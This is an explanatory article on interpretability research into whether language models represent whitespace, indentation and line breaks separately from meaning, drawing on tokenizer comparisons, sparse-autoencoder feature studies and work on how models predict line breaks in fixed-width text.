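# Whether language models represent formatting separately from meaning

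## What does a language model receive when text contains spaces, indents and line breaks?

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Formatting is the arrangement of text by spaces, indentation, line breaks and blank lines. For example, a blank line ends a paragraph, spaces align the columns of a table, and an indent places a line of code inside a function. Content is the meaning of the text or, for code, what the program does.

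A language model receives formatting and content together, as one sequence of numbers. Before the model runs, a separate program splits the text into units, which often combine formatting and content. A model that distinguishes the two has learned to do so from examples. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, want to know whether models learn this distinction, in which parts of the network, and what they use it for.

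### How a tokenizer cuts up whitespace

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or stretches of whitespace. Each token in the tokenizer's vocabulary has an ID number, which picks out one row of a table of vectors called the embedding table (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). The model receives only those rows. Training sets the values in them, and the ID numbers are arbitrary. Nothing in the input marks a token of three spaces as related to a token of seven.

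Most tokenizers in use build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Which stretches of whitespace get a token therefore depends on the sample. The first merge in GPT-4's vocabulary joined two spaces, which Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, take as a sign that the sample contained a lot of Python code.

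Before any merging, a rule splits the text into chunks, and merges never cross chunk boundaries. Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, print the rules for GPT-2 and GPT-4 side by side. Both let a chunk include one space before a word. GPT-2's vocabulary therefore has "Example" as token 16281 and the same word with a leading space as token 17934, and their two rows in the embedding table start training with no connection. Most spaces in ordinary prose reach the model this way, as part of a word's token. Willison, a programmer, lists more examples on his weblog, such as "the" with its leading space (262), and points out that sentences need fewer tokens as a result.

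When several spaces precede a word, the rule attaches the last one to the word and leaves the others as a chunk. GPT-2 encodes each space in that chunk as a separate token, number 220, while GPT-4 merges them into one token. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a tokenizer with tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. The Pythia models, used in many interpretability studies, have the same tokenizer. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some versions of OpenAI's tokenizer have tokens for runs of up to 65 spaces.

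Altıntaş and colleagues compared how fourteen widely used tokenizers handle whitespace. Eight, including those of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, learn from data how to divide up runs of whitespace. Gemma 2 and Phi-3 have predefined tokens for runs of different lengths. GPT-2 uses one token per whitespace character, and ByT5 works on raw bytes. mBERT and XGLM turn tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces into a single space, so a model that uses either tokenizer never receives indentation and cannot represent it.

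This loss can also happen by accident. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a description of a Turkish language model, reports that the tokenizer library SentencePiece removes consecutive spaces through an easily overlooked setting and, by default, does not learn tokens made only of whitespace. Without indentation, two different Python programs can turn into the same token sequence. After the developers allowed whitespace tokens, a five-line Python function took 30 tokens instead of 46. With the indentation removed, it took 26, so keeping the indentation added four tokens.

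GPT-2 and GPT-4 also handle line breaks differently. GPT-2's rule keeps punctuation and line breaks in separate chunks, while GPT-4's rule puts a punctuation mark in the same chunk as any line breaks that come directly after it.

Two short texts illustrate these points. One is a Python function whose first line is `def add(a, b):` and whose second line, indented by four spaces, is `return a + b`. The other has two paragraphs, "The rain stopped." and "We went out.", separated by a blank line. In the table, ␣ stands for a space and ↵ for a line break. OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 tokenizer as cl100k_base.

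| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | GPT-4 | `def` `␣add` `(a` `,` `␣b` `):↵` `␣␣␣` `␣return` `␣a` `␣+` `␣b` | 11 |
| Function | GPT-2 | `def` `␣add` `(` `a` `,` `␣b` `):` `↵` `␣` `␣` `␣` `␣return` `␣a` `␣+` `␣b` | 15 |
| Paragraphs | GPT-4 | `The` `␣rain` `␣stopped` `.↵↵` `We` `␣went` `␣out` `.` | 8 |
| Paragraphs | Gemma 2 | `The` `␣rain` `␣stopped` `.` `↵↵` `We` `␣went` `␣out` `.` | 9 |
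| Paragraphs | GPT-2 | `The` `␣rain` `␣stopped` `.` `↵` `↵` `We` `␣went` `␣out` `.` | 10 |

GPT-4's rule splits the function from left to right. `def` comes first, with no space before it, and `add` includes the space before it. The opening bracket joins the `a` because the rule allows any single character other than a letter, a digit or a line break in front of a word. The closing bracket, the colon and the line break become one token. The first three of the indent's four spaces form the next token, and the fourth joins `return`.

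A formatting token is a token that contains only whitespace or line breaks. GPT-4's tokenization of the function has exactly one, a run of three spaces from the four-space indent. The fourth space shares a token with a Python keyword, and the line break shares one with the punctuation that opens the function's body. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that splitting the indent this way makes code harder for a model, and their own rule keeps the four spaces together. They report no experiments that test this, but call for some.

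The blank line between the paragraphs is two formatting tokens for GPT-2, one for Gemma 2 and none for GPT-4. Llama 3, like GPT-4, joins the blank line to the full stop before it. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama 3 model for most of its work, but switched to Gemma 2 for a token-by-token study of paragraph endings so that it could examine the full stop and the blank line separately. Comparing models from several families requires a rule that does not depend on the tokenizer. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) counts every token that contains at least one line break as a line break. This rule is enough to check whether a model puts a break in the right place, but it does not separate tokens that contain only formatting from those that also contain other text, which is a drawback for studying whether formatting has its own representation.

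Token boundaries can also affect a model's output. Athiwaratkun and colleagues describe a prompt that ends with a closing bracket where Python code would normally continue with a colon. In the training text, the two characters usually appeared as the single token `):`, so the bracket alone is unusual in that position and can make the model's continuation worse. Adding or deleting one whitespace character can shift token boundaries in the same way, so an experimenter who changes only a text's formatting may also change the tokens for its words.

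### What the model does with the tokens

Inside the model every token has a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. It begins as the token's row from the embedding table. A stack of layers then revises it, and each layer adds its output to the vector without overwriting what was there. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ does this:

$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + \text{output of layer } l \text{ at position } i$$

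This running sum is called the residual stream. It has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The model uses the final value of the residual stream to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads are the components of a layer that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token so far, then copies information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Because heads cannot use later tokens, the vector at a line break can collect information from any of the text before the break, but not from the text after it.

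A feature is a direction in the residual stream, or a small family of directions, that stands for a property of the input or of the coming output. How far a vector extends along the direction is the feature's activity, and researchers say that the feature fires where the activity is high. Single neurons make poor features, since many of them respond in several unrelated contexts. One proposed explanation is superposition: the model has more features than dimensions and places them along directions that overlap a little. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. From a vector $x$ it computes a list of activities $c$ and then a reconstruction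 $\hat{x}$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_k c_k f_k$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the $f_k$ are the dictionary's directions (the rows of $M$), and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, so most features are zero for any one token. In Pythia models, the method produced features that fire only on apostrophes, only on full stops, or only on line breaks. On an automatic measure of interpretability, these dictionaries scored much higher than those of older methods in the early layers but hardly higher in the last layer. Failing to find a feature in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers.

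An autoencoder finds whatever features it can, whereas a probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen, such as the depth of the indent. The probe is a simple function, typically $w \cdot x + b$, fitted to predict that property from the vector. Good predictions show that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so T-Tech describes its own probes as correlational. Pochinkov and colleagues also warn that a complex enough probe can use correlated information to work out a property the model never computed, and that a probe may fail only because it is the wrong kind.

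Causal claims need an intervention. Ablation removes a component or a direction, and the researcher then looks at what the model gets wrong. When Cunningham and colleagues subtracted an apostrophe feature from the residual stream, the logit that fell the most was the one for "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's". Patching replaces an activation with one from another input. In the same study the model had to complete sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to somebody. The researchers ran a variant with a different name in place of Bob, saved the feature activities $\bar{c}$ from that run, and wrote a chosen set $F$ of them into the original run:

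$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j) f_j$$

If a few features are enough to bring the model's predictions close to those for the other sentence, those features carry the difference between the two sentences.

### Formatting tokens and formatting features

A formatting token is a position in the sequence, while a formatting feature is a direction in the residual stream whose activity varies with the text's formatting and not its content. Either can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because formatting tokens are the obvious place to look for formatting features.

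Formatting features can be active on ordinary words. To wrap text at a fixed width, a model needs some record of how far along the line each word is, and it has to keep that record on the words in the middle of the line. GPT-4's version of the two paragraphs has no tokens made up only of formatting, so any representation of the paragraph break has to be on `.↵↵` or on the words after it.

Formatting tokens can also carry content, as Pochinkov and colleagues showed by patching. They gave the model a prompt containing only a blank line, replaced the residual stream at that blank line with values saved at a paragraph break in a real text, and let the model continue. Its output resembled the real text's next paragraph far less closely than when the model had the whole text to work from, but clearly more closely than when it continued from an unpatched blank line. The patched and unpatched prompts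 were identical, so the extra resemblance can only have come from the saved values.

The fact that a vector belongs to a line break is therefore no evidence that the model represents formatting separately from meaning. A feature that fires on every line-break token and nowhere else is also less informative than it looks, because it may encode only the token's identity and nothing about the surrounding layout.

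### Three meanings of "separate"

Researchers who ask whether models separate formatting from content can mean at least three things, and each has its own test.

Selective firing is the weakest. A feature fires selectively if its activity changes when a text's formatting changes but not when only the content does. Formatting and content go together in natural text. Code has indents and verse has short lines, so a feature that seems to track indentation may instead track the presence of code. Convincing evidence comes from matched texts that use the same layout for different words and different layouts for the same words.

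Independent directions is a claim about geometry: a researcher can read or remove the formatting information and leave the content information as it was, and the other way round. Suppose a unit vector $u$ carries formatting and a unit vector $v$ carries some piece of content. Removing $u$ turns $x$ into $x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$, and the content reading becomes

$$v \cdot x' = v \cdot x - (u \cdot x)(u \cdot v)$$

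If $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, then $u \cdot v = 0$ and the reading does not change. If $u \cdot v = 0.5$, it shifts by half of the formatting reading. When a model has more features than dimensions, the features cannot all be at exact right angles, so chance is a fairer comparison. In 512 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. The experimenter also has to train a new probe after the removal, because the same information may remain along a direction that the first probe did not use.

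Specific effects is the strictest of the three. The researcher changes the formatting representation and checks whether only the model's predictions about formatting change, such as whether a line break comes next or how deep the next indent is. Mixed tokens complicate the scoring because a rise in the probability of `.↵↵` affects predictions about both the layout and the end of the sentence.

In Python, indentation is part of the syntax, and moving a line four spaces to the left can take it out of a loop or a function. A model that reads Python correctly should therefore change its predictions about content when its representation of the indent changes. If it fails the test of specific effects on such text, the reason may be that it has learned the syntax.

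The tests can give different results. A selective feature may lie along a direction that overlaps with content. Two directions may be independent in one layer, but a later layer may still use both to predict the next word.

At the two extremes, a model could represent formatting and content completely separately or completely mixed together. With full separation, it would have one set of features for formatting and another for content, and neither would affect the other's predictions. With full mixing, it would have no general representation of a line break, only representations that depend on the context, such as a line break in a poem or a line break after a Python colon.

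| Test | Full separation predicts | Full mixing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selective firing | Features that follow the layout across prose, tables and code | Features that follow a layout only together with a kind of content |
| Independent directions | Removing formatting leaves content probes as accurate as before, and the reverse | Every removal that erases formatting damages content too |
| Specific effects | Interventions move only predictions of whitespace and line breaks | Interventions move predictions of words as well |

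Tokens can be designed by hand to separate formatting fully from meaning. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) describes a statistical model of source code in which indentation and spacing have their own tokens, apart from those for names and literal values. The system's formatting suggestions never fell below a mean accuracy of 96%. Present-day tokenizers no longer keep this division, and routinely produce mixed tokens such as `):↵` and `␣return`. The embedding row for `.↵↵` is a single vector, but a model could learn to build it as the sum of a direction for the full stop and a direction for the blank line, so mixed tokens are not yet evidence that models fully mix formatting with meaning.

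## Are there features that respond to whitespace whatever the text says?

Researchers can easily find dictionary features that seem to fire selectively on whitespace, such as the line-break features that Cunningham and colleagues found in Pythia models. It is much harder to show that such a feature responds to formatting in general rather than to one frequent token or one kind of document.

### Whitespace features in public dictionaries

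Researchers publish feature dictionaries on the website Neuronpedia. A typical entry includes a label for the feature, its density (the share of tokens on which it fires) and the tokens it promotes (those whose logits rise most when it is active). A language model usually writes the label after seeing tokens and the feature's activity on them. The promoted tokens come from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, so they omit any effects the feature has through later layers.

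| Feature | Where it is | Automatic label, shortened | Density | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 26311 | Layer 0 of 6 | Whitespace characters or line breaks | 3.7% | `conscious`, `§`, `␣repertoire` |
| Gemma 2 2B, 603 | Layer 12 of 26 | Whitespace or formatting characters | 0.23% | Ten tokens that contain an invisible character |
| Gemma 2 9B, 12448 | Layer 21 of 42 | Whitespace or empty content that indicates layout | 0.54% | `transQ`, `出版年`, `modelBuilder` |

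None of the three can be a feature for whitespace in general. Most words' tokens include a leading space, so such a feature would fire on most tokens, but the most active of the three fires on about one token in 27.

The Pythia feature belongs to a dictionary for the output of the first layer's feed-forward network (MLP), the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. The tokens Neuronpedia lists as promoted by the feature have no visible link to whitespace. Five more layers follow, so the feature may still affect line-break predictions through them.

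The Gemma 2 2B feature looks more specific than its label. The ten tokens it promotes most all contain an invisible character, apparently the zero-width space, which web pages use to mark where a long word may break. The character stands alone in some tokens and follows a closing bracket, full stop, comma or dollar sign in others. Three of the ten tokens the feature suppresses most appear to end in a line break, which would be odd for a general whitespace feature. Before training, the output matrix holds unrelated vectors for the ten promoted tokens, so a single direction that raises them all must result from training. The invisible character is the only thing they obviously share. This is good evidence that the model has learned what different tokens with the same whitespace character have in common, although a zero-width space has little to do with layout.

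On Neuronpedia, the Gemma 2 9B feature has a second automatic label, from GPT-5, which describes unusual spacing characters in tables, lists and metadata. Most of the tokens the feature promotes contain no whitespace. Three of them, `出版年` ("year of publication"), `gyhoeddwyd` (Welsh for "published") and `GEBURTS` (the start of German words such as the one for "date of birth"), fit the label's mention of metadata, since words like these appear in library catalogues and biographical records. The feature may therefore respond to spacing only in a certain kind of document, as full mixing predicts. This is a guess, because tokens such as `modelBuilder` do not fit it.

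### Five labels for one unit

Labels for the same unit can differ widely, as they do for unit 584 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small. The unit's Neuronpedia entry lists no dictionary, so it may be a single neuron rather than a dictionary feature. Users wrote four of its labels: "the newline token", "space", "the token" followed by a blank between quotation marks, and "whitespace token following punctuation". GPT-4 Turbo wrote the fifth, "format-related texts, such as instructions or addresses". None of the labels has a score for how well it predicts the unit's activity.

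Some of the disagreement may be about display. A web page shows a line break between quotation marks as an ordinary gap, so the label with the blank could refer to a line break or a space. Other differences are real, and GPT-2's tokenizer makes them easy to test because it encodes a lone space and a line break as different tokens:

- If the unit detects line breaks, it should fire at the end of a line of verse that has no punctuation.
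- If it detects whitespace after punctuation, it should stay silent there, but fire on an extra space after a full stop.
- If it detects format-related text, it should also fire on the words of a street address.

Only the last label describes the unit as detecting a kind of content. Someone searching for formatting features by label could include unit 584 or leave it out, depending on which label came up.

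Automatic labels can also describe the labelling procedure itself. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to describe 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model. For each feature, the prompt contained the 16 contexts with the highest activity, with double angle brackets around the token on which the feature fired. Many of the resulting labels describe tokens in double angle brackets, probably because the labelling model treated the prompt's highlighting as part of the text. The analysts put 21 labels in a group called "Markers", and most of those mention the brackets. Some even describe the feature as firing on a bracketed token whatever its meaning, which could be mistaken for evidence of a pure formatting feature.

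### How much of a dictionary is about surface form?

In the SmolLM2 study, Marcílio-Jr and Eler also turned each feature's label into a vector, arranged the vectors on a map and named the clusters by hand. One cluster, "Punctuations", contains features whose labels mention sentence boundaries. Several of these labels list full stops, dashes and line breaks together as ways of ending a sentence or paragraph. If the labels are right, these features respond to a boundary whether a symbol or whitespace marks it, so they are not formatting features in the strict sense.

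Two features in a smaller group, "Section boundary", are labelled as responding to list markers and breaks between items in medical text. They could be further examples of features that need both a layout and a topic, or the medical pattern could result from looking only at the 16 strongest contexts. The map gives no proportions. It also arranges features by their descriptions rather than their activity, so a systematic labelling error can produce a cluster.

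In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted whitespace features in several dictionaries. Each dictionary had 65,536 features and was trained on the same billion tokens, at layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. Their standard sparse autoencoder reconstructs each token's vector. The alternatives work on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the vectors in a chunk, Cross-Chunk uses that average to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both.

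For the census, the researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, they gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten passages from different documents in which the feature was strongly active. The feature passed if one stable concept or function covered at least six of the passages and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, markup, punctuation and local syntax. The pass rate was 17.2% in the standard dictionary and 34.8% in the Mean-Chunk dictionary.

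A feature in the standard dictionary fails if the judge finds that it responds to surface form or finds no pattern in it. Wang and colleagues do not report the two kinds of failure separately, so the 83% failure rate does not show how many features respond to surface form. The census also does not separate whitespace from other surface properties.

The comparison between dictionaries is more useful, because the share of semantic features doubled even though the model, the layer and the training text were the same. The share of features about surface form therefore depends on how researchers train the dictionary, not only on the model. Averaging also dilutes a single line break, which makes up one thirty-second of the average for the shortest chunks and far less for the longest. An indent on every line contributes many times, so chunk-level dictionaries should be better at finding a layout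 that runs through a whole passage than at finding isolated breaks.

A further experiment suggests that token-level features can follow wording closely. The researchers chose features for backtracking, the revision of a plan after an obstacle, then rewrote the passages without cue words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the features from the two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. The test was designed to be hard for the token-level features, since the rewriting removed the words they had fired on.

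### Why dictionaries fill up with common tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, attribute the abundance of surface features to token frequency. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. An autoencoder minimises its average error, and reconstructing the frequent sequences well reduces that error most. In a widely used set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens in all three layers they examined. The frequent pairs with low error included pairs with a line break, as well as "of the" and "in the".

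Their remedy gives the autoencoder a separate table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the notation of the previous section, the reconstruction for a token $t$ becomes

$$\hat{x} = \sum_k c_k f_k + b + L(t)$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $L(t)$ is the table's entry for $t$. The entry starts as the vector that the model computes for $t$ with no other text before it, and training then adjusts it. Since the table supplies whatever is typical of the token, the features only have to account for the effect of context. Fewer than 5% of features in these dictionaries fired strongly on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features per dictionary, mean complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for one type of autoencoder, a result that the researchers call preliminary.

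This design helps with whitespace because it makes a feature that only identifies the line-break token redundant, so any line-break feature that remains has to depend on context. Dooms and Wilhelm list one such feature in layer 8, which fires on a full stop, a line break and then a number like "3.2". It responds to this combination of formatting and symbols, which marks a new numbered section, and doesn't respond to line breaks in ordinary prose.

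Dictionary size can also affect whether a general whitespace feature appears. Dooms and Wilhelm found that features in medium-sized dictionaries often cover several tokens, while those in large ones cover specific tokens. A feature that covers whitespace runs of several lengths might therefore split into one feature per length in a larger dictionary. Finding or not finding a general feature is weak evidence about the model unless the result holds across dictionary sizes.

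Frequency also affects which features a dictionary misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If real models behave similarly, a dictionary will readily find a feature for line breaks but may miss one for a rare layout, such as a column of right-aligned numbers.

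### Is there a direction for "begins with a space"?

Interpretability researchers often give "begins with a space" as an example of a property with its own direction in the embedding table. If they are right, the row for `␣culture` would be the row for `culture` plus a vector that is the same for every word. The model would then represent the simplest kind of formatting separately from the word before its first layer runs.

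*Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) measured the similarity between tokens that differ only in a leading space. Between 22% and 32% of the tokens in the Llama, Qwen and Phi vocabularies belong to such a pair. In Llama 3.1 8B, the embeddings of the two tokens in a pair had a mean cosine similarity of 0.369, against 0.016 for random pairs of tokens. In the 70B model, the figures were 0.386 and 0.008. A word's two embeddings are therefore related but far from interchangeable.

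These figures do not establish a common direction. Suppose that the word contributes a vector $w$ and the space a vector $d$ at right angles to it, so that the twins are $w + d$ and $w - d$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - \lVert d \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2}$$

This equals 0.369 when $d$ is about 0.68 times as long as $w$. The formula is the same whether $d$ is one vector shared by every word or a different vector for each word. The similarity of random pairs does not show which is true either. A shared $d$ would make two tokens more similar if both begin with a space and less similar if only one does, and these effects cancel if about half the tokens begin with a space.

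One could test this directly by computing the difference between the twins in each pair, averaging the differences over half of the pairs, and checking how much of the variation in the other half that average explains. It should explain much of the variation if the pairs share a direction, and almost none if the difference is specific to each pair. Alternatively, one could train a probe to detect the leading space on some words and test it on others.

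Either test could succeed for reasons that have little to do with spacing. A token with a leading space starts a word, while its twin often continues one, as `culture` can in a longer compound. The tokens with a leading space were also about 2.5 to 2.7 times as frequent as their twins when Hamilton and Mimno counted them in a large sample of text under the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers. A direction that separates the two groups might therefore represent "starts a word" or "is a frequent token". To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would need cases where they conflict, such as the first word of a line, which starts a word but usually has no leading space.

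### Would an untrained model have the same features?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, raise the most serious doubt about evidence from sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

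In a control condition, the researchers replaced a token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random models do so well because a token normally enters with the same vector every time, and random layers leave enough of that vector intact for an autoencoder to find it. A line break is frequent and always has the same embedding, so a random model should yield a clean, easily labelled line-break feature even though it has learned nothing about lines, paragraphs or code.

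The result does not make every feature in a trained model an artefact. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature fires on, and found that features became less tied to single tokens in later layers only in trained models. A sharper test for whitespace is whether one feature fires on runs of many lengths, and on line breaks with and without attached punctuation. Such a feature would be hard to explain without learning, because runs of three and seven spaces, for example, have unrelated embeddings before training, and nothing in a random model would lead an autoencoder to group them. Among the public examples, the Gemma 2 2B feature comes closest to this, because the tokens it promotes share a character but not an embedding.

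Showing that the model uses a learned feature still requires an intervention, and standard intervention benchmarks are not enough. Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with one part kept at or near random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to maintain a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a causal test of whether one fact about a city can be replaced without changing the others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained dictionaries.

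The directions in that version are less random than "close to random" suggests. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to a random direction still has a component of length 0.6 that training can change, which leaves a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the causal score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained dictionaries, so the benchmark does detect some learning. But a dictionary of 73,728 random directions can still reach much of the trained score, so a good average score is weak evidence about any single feature.

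A causal test of a whitespace feature has to change that feature and measure the predictions it should affect. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe experiment is a suitable model. For a line-break feature, the experimenter would add or remove its direction in prose, verse and code, record the change in the logits for line breaks and for words, and repeat the procedure with random directions of the same length. The results can show that a feature was mislabeled. Some features that researchers first took for newline detectors turned out to track the position within a line.

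## How does a model know when a line is full?

Suppose a program wraps the Gettysburg Address so that no line has more than 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34, which leaves room for 6. The next word, `␣fathers`, needs 8 with its leading space, so the program breaks the line. A language model continuing this text should predict the break in the same place. But the model doesn't receive the tokens' lengths, and it has to predict the break before producing the word that would not fit.

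The model also has to infer the limit. Each break shows that the line fitted and that the next word would have made it too long, and these two facts narrow the limit down:

| Line ends with | Characters in the line | Next word needs | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| `our` | 34 | 8 (`␣fathers`) | 34 to 41 |
| `continent,` | 40 | 2 (`␣a`) | 40 or 41 |
| `and` | 39 | 10 (`␣dedicated`) | 40 or 41 |
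| `all` | 37 | 4 (`␣men`) | 40 |

A model cannot infer the line limit before the first break. Even a model that counted perfectly would be uncertain at the fourth break, because "men" would have fitted if the limit were 41.

Neural networks tracked line length well before today's language models. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) describes a cell whose value starts high after each line break and falls with every character until the next one. The network read one character at a time, so it could count by changing the cell's value slightly at each step. A model that reads tokens has to add up their different lengths instead. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) clusters a model's predictions by their gradients, the changes that training on each prediction would make to the model's parameters. For Pythia-70M,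 line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 clusters. Even a very small model therefore seems to learn line breaking as a separate skill, though the cluster does not show how.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

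Their main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters, whose last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and `␣aluminum` would bring it to 51, so Haiku predicts a line break. The archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), compares this prompt with one that uses atomic number 50. The next word there is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. The two prompts have the same layout and differ only in the atomic number, so predicting line breaks requires content as well as formatting, however the model represents the two.

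### Adding up token lengths

The calculation starts with the length of each token, which Haiku's embedding table represents. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the table's rows for tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the first two directions, the averages lay in a circle in order of length, an arrangement that only training can have produced.

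Attention heads then add the lengths up. Gurnee and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified head that gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to each token since the last line break and the remainder to the line break itself. The line break contributes nothing to the output. Each other token contributes a vector in a fixed direction $u$ whose size is the token's length $\ell_t$:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \Big(\sum_t \ell_t\Big) u$$

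If every word in the first line of the Gettysburg Address is one token, the token lengths, including leading spaces, are 4, 6, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 4, which sum to 34. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the output is $0.05 \times 34 = 1.7$ along $u$. This head can handle at most 20 tokens, because its attention weights sum to 1 and each token gets 0.05.

Haiku's real heads are individually cruder. For roughly the first four tokens of a line, one head in layer 0 attends only to the previous line break, raises the estimates for counts of 5 to 20 characters and lowers those for 30 to 80. Further along the line, it stops attending to the line break and spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its default estimate is then about 40 characters, the combined length of eight tokens of about five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

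Other heads switch away from the line break at different points, so the sum of their outputs gives a more precise count than any one head. Together, five heads in layer 0 explain 93% of the variation in the count ($R^2 = 0.93$), and eleven heads from the first two layers explain 97%. The heads in layer 1 work similarly but can also use layer 0's estimate. Gurnee and colleagues left the feed-forward networks out of this analysis because attention affects the count four times as much as they do.

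### Ten features on one curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would still leave a typical error of about five characters. A second kind of probe, which picks one of 150 possible counts, also had a typical error of five. At this early stage, the count is precise enough to show that a line is nearly full, but not to settle a case like `␣men`, which misses the limit by one character.

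The researchers then looked for the count in a crosscoder with 10 million features. They found ten features in layers 1 and 2 that each fire over a range of positions in the line. For example, one feature active at the end of the aluminum prompt seemed to fire between 35 and 55 characters. The ranges overlap, so most positions activate two features, and the ranges get wider further along the line.

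These features pass the test of selective firing, at least for prose. The researchers averaged each feature's activity over many different texts, and wrapping prose at different widths puts the same kinds of words at every position in a line. They did not run the same check on code. Dictionaries of three sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so the ten are unlikely to be an accident of dictionary size. There was some splitting, however, with three features covering roughly the same stretch, from 20 to 45 characters. One is active at all line widths, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active close to the limit. These differences all concern layout rather than the meaning of the text.

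Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve. A curve like this, along which a continuous quantity varies, is called a feature manifold. The ten features mark points along it, and the sum of the two or three active at a given count approximates the average for that count. The features and the curve therefore describe the same representation. The researchers found similar curves for other quantities, including the row and column numbers of tables.

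### Why one number would not be enough

Storing the count as a position along one straight line would cause two problems, although the linear probe's high $R^2$ might suggest that Haiku does this.

An attention head compares a query with a key by taking their dot product. If the count $i$ and the line width $k$ were each represented as a single number, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, so it would keep rising as the line got longer instead of peaking near the limit. If they are represented as points on a curve, the dot product can measure how close the points are, so it can be highest when the count is near a particular width.

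The second problem is resolution. If the model represented 150 counts as evenly spaced points on a straight line, the vector for the last would have to be far longer than the vector for the first. Layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before they use it, which would push the vectors for large counts close together. The model could instead give each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others, but 150 directions would take up far too much of the residual stream. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using far less of it.

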